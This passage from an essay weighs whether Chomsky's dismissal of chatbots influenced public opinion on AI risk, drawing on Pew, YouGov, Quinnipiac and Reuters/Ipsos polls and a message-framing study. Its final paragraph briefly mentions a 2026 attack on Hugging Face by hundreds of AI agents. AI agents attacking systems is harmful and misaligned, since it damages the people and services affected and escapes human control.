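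Messages can also differ in whether they lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. The essay also warned about the present, but harm to science and ethics is much more abstract than losing a job.

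### Influence that polls would miss

An essay with a few million readers can matter if some of them are journalists, researchers or officials. The articles in Futurism and Fortune are small examples of Chomsky's essay influencing journalists.

Chomsky's claims also prompted several of the experiments on impossible languages. In this case, his dismissal led people to examine the models more closely rather than ignore them, although the experiments had little to do with whether the models were dangerous.

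No legislator, regulator or school is known to have cited the essay as a reason to do less about AI. This is only weak evidence that the essay influenced none of them, because officials rarely record which article shaped their thinking. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of officials from 2022 and 2023, before and after the essay. Such surveys can show whether officials changed their minds, but they cannot link a change to Chomsky unless they include questions about what officials had read.

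Dismissals might also affect how much people care about a danger they already believe in. In the survey that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. A politician could reasonably conclude that the issue would win few votes. Respected sceptics may have helped keep AI a low priority by making it sound like hype, but ordinary worries about prices or health care could also explain it.

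### Other reasons for what people think

People can judge chatbots from their own experience as well as from what intellectuals wrote. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has better evidence of what it can do than an essay about its first version provides.

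People who use AI are more positive about it. YouGov found in June 2025 that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Using AI may make people like it, or people who like it may use it more. Pew's measure of concern stayed level while use grew, so if use does reassure people, something else must have offset that effect.

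Fear of job losses is one possible influence on public opinion about AI, and people can hold it whether or not they think a chatbot understands anything. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

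Warnings from AI developers probably mattered more than dismissals from outsiders. YouGov linked the 2023 jump in Britain to a Center for AI Safety statement, endorsed by senior figures in the field, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned over similar fears, and several AI companies called for a slower pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that month, 69% had followed the news about a slowdown and 55% thought it would be a good thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

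The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain Pew's figures, since its last survey ended two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Later polls found only small changes. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, which began in March 2026, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be sampling error. Quinnipiac University found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. An attack by hundreds of AI agents and weeks of alarming headlines had barely affected that figure, so a poll would be very unlikely to detect the effect of a single essay.
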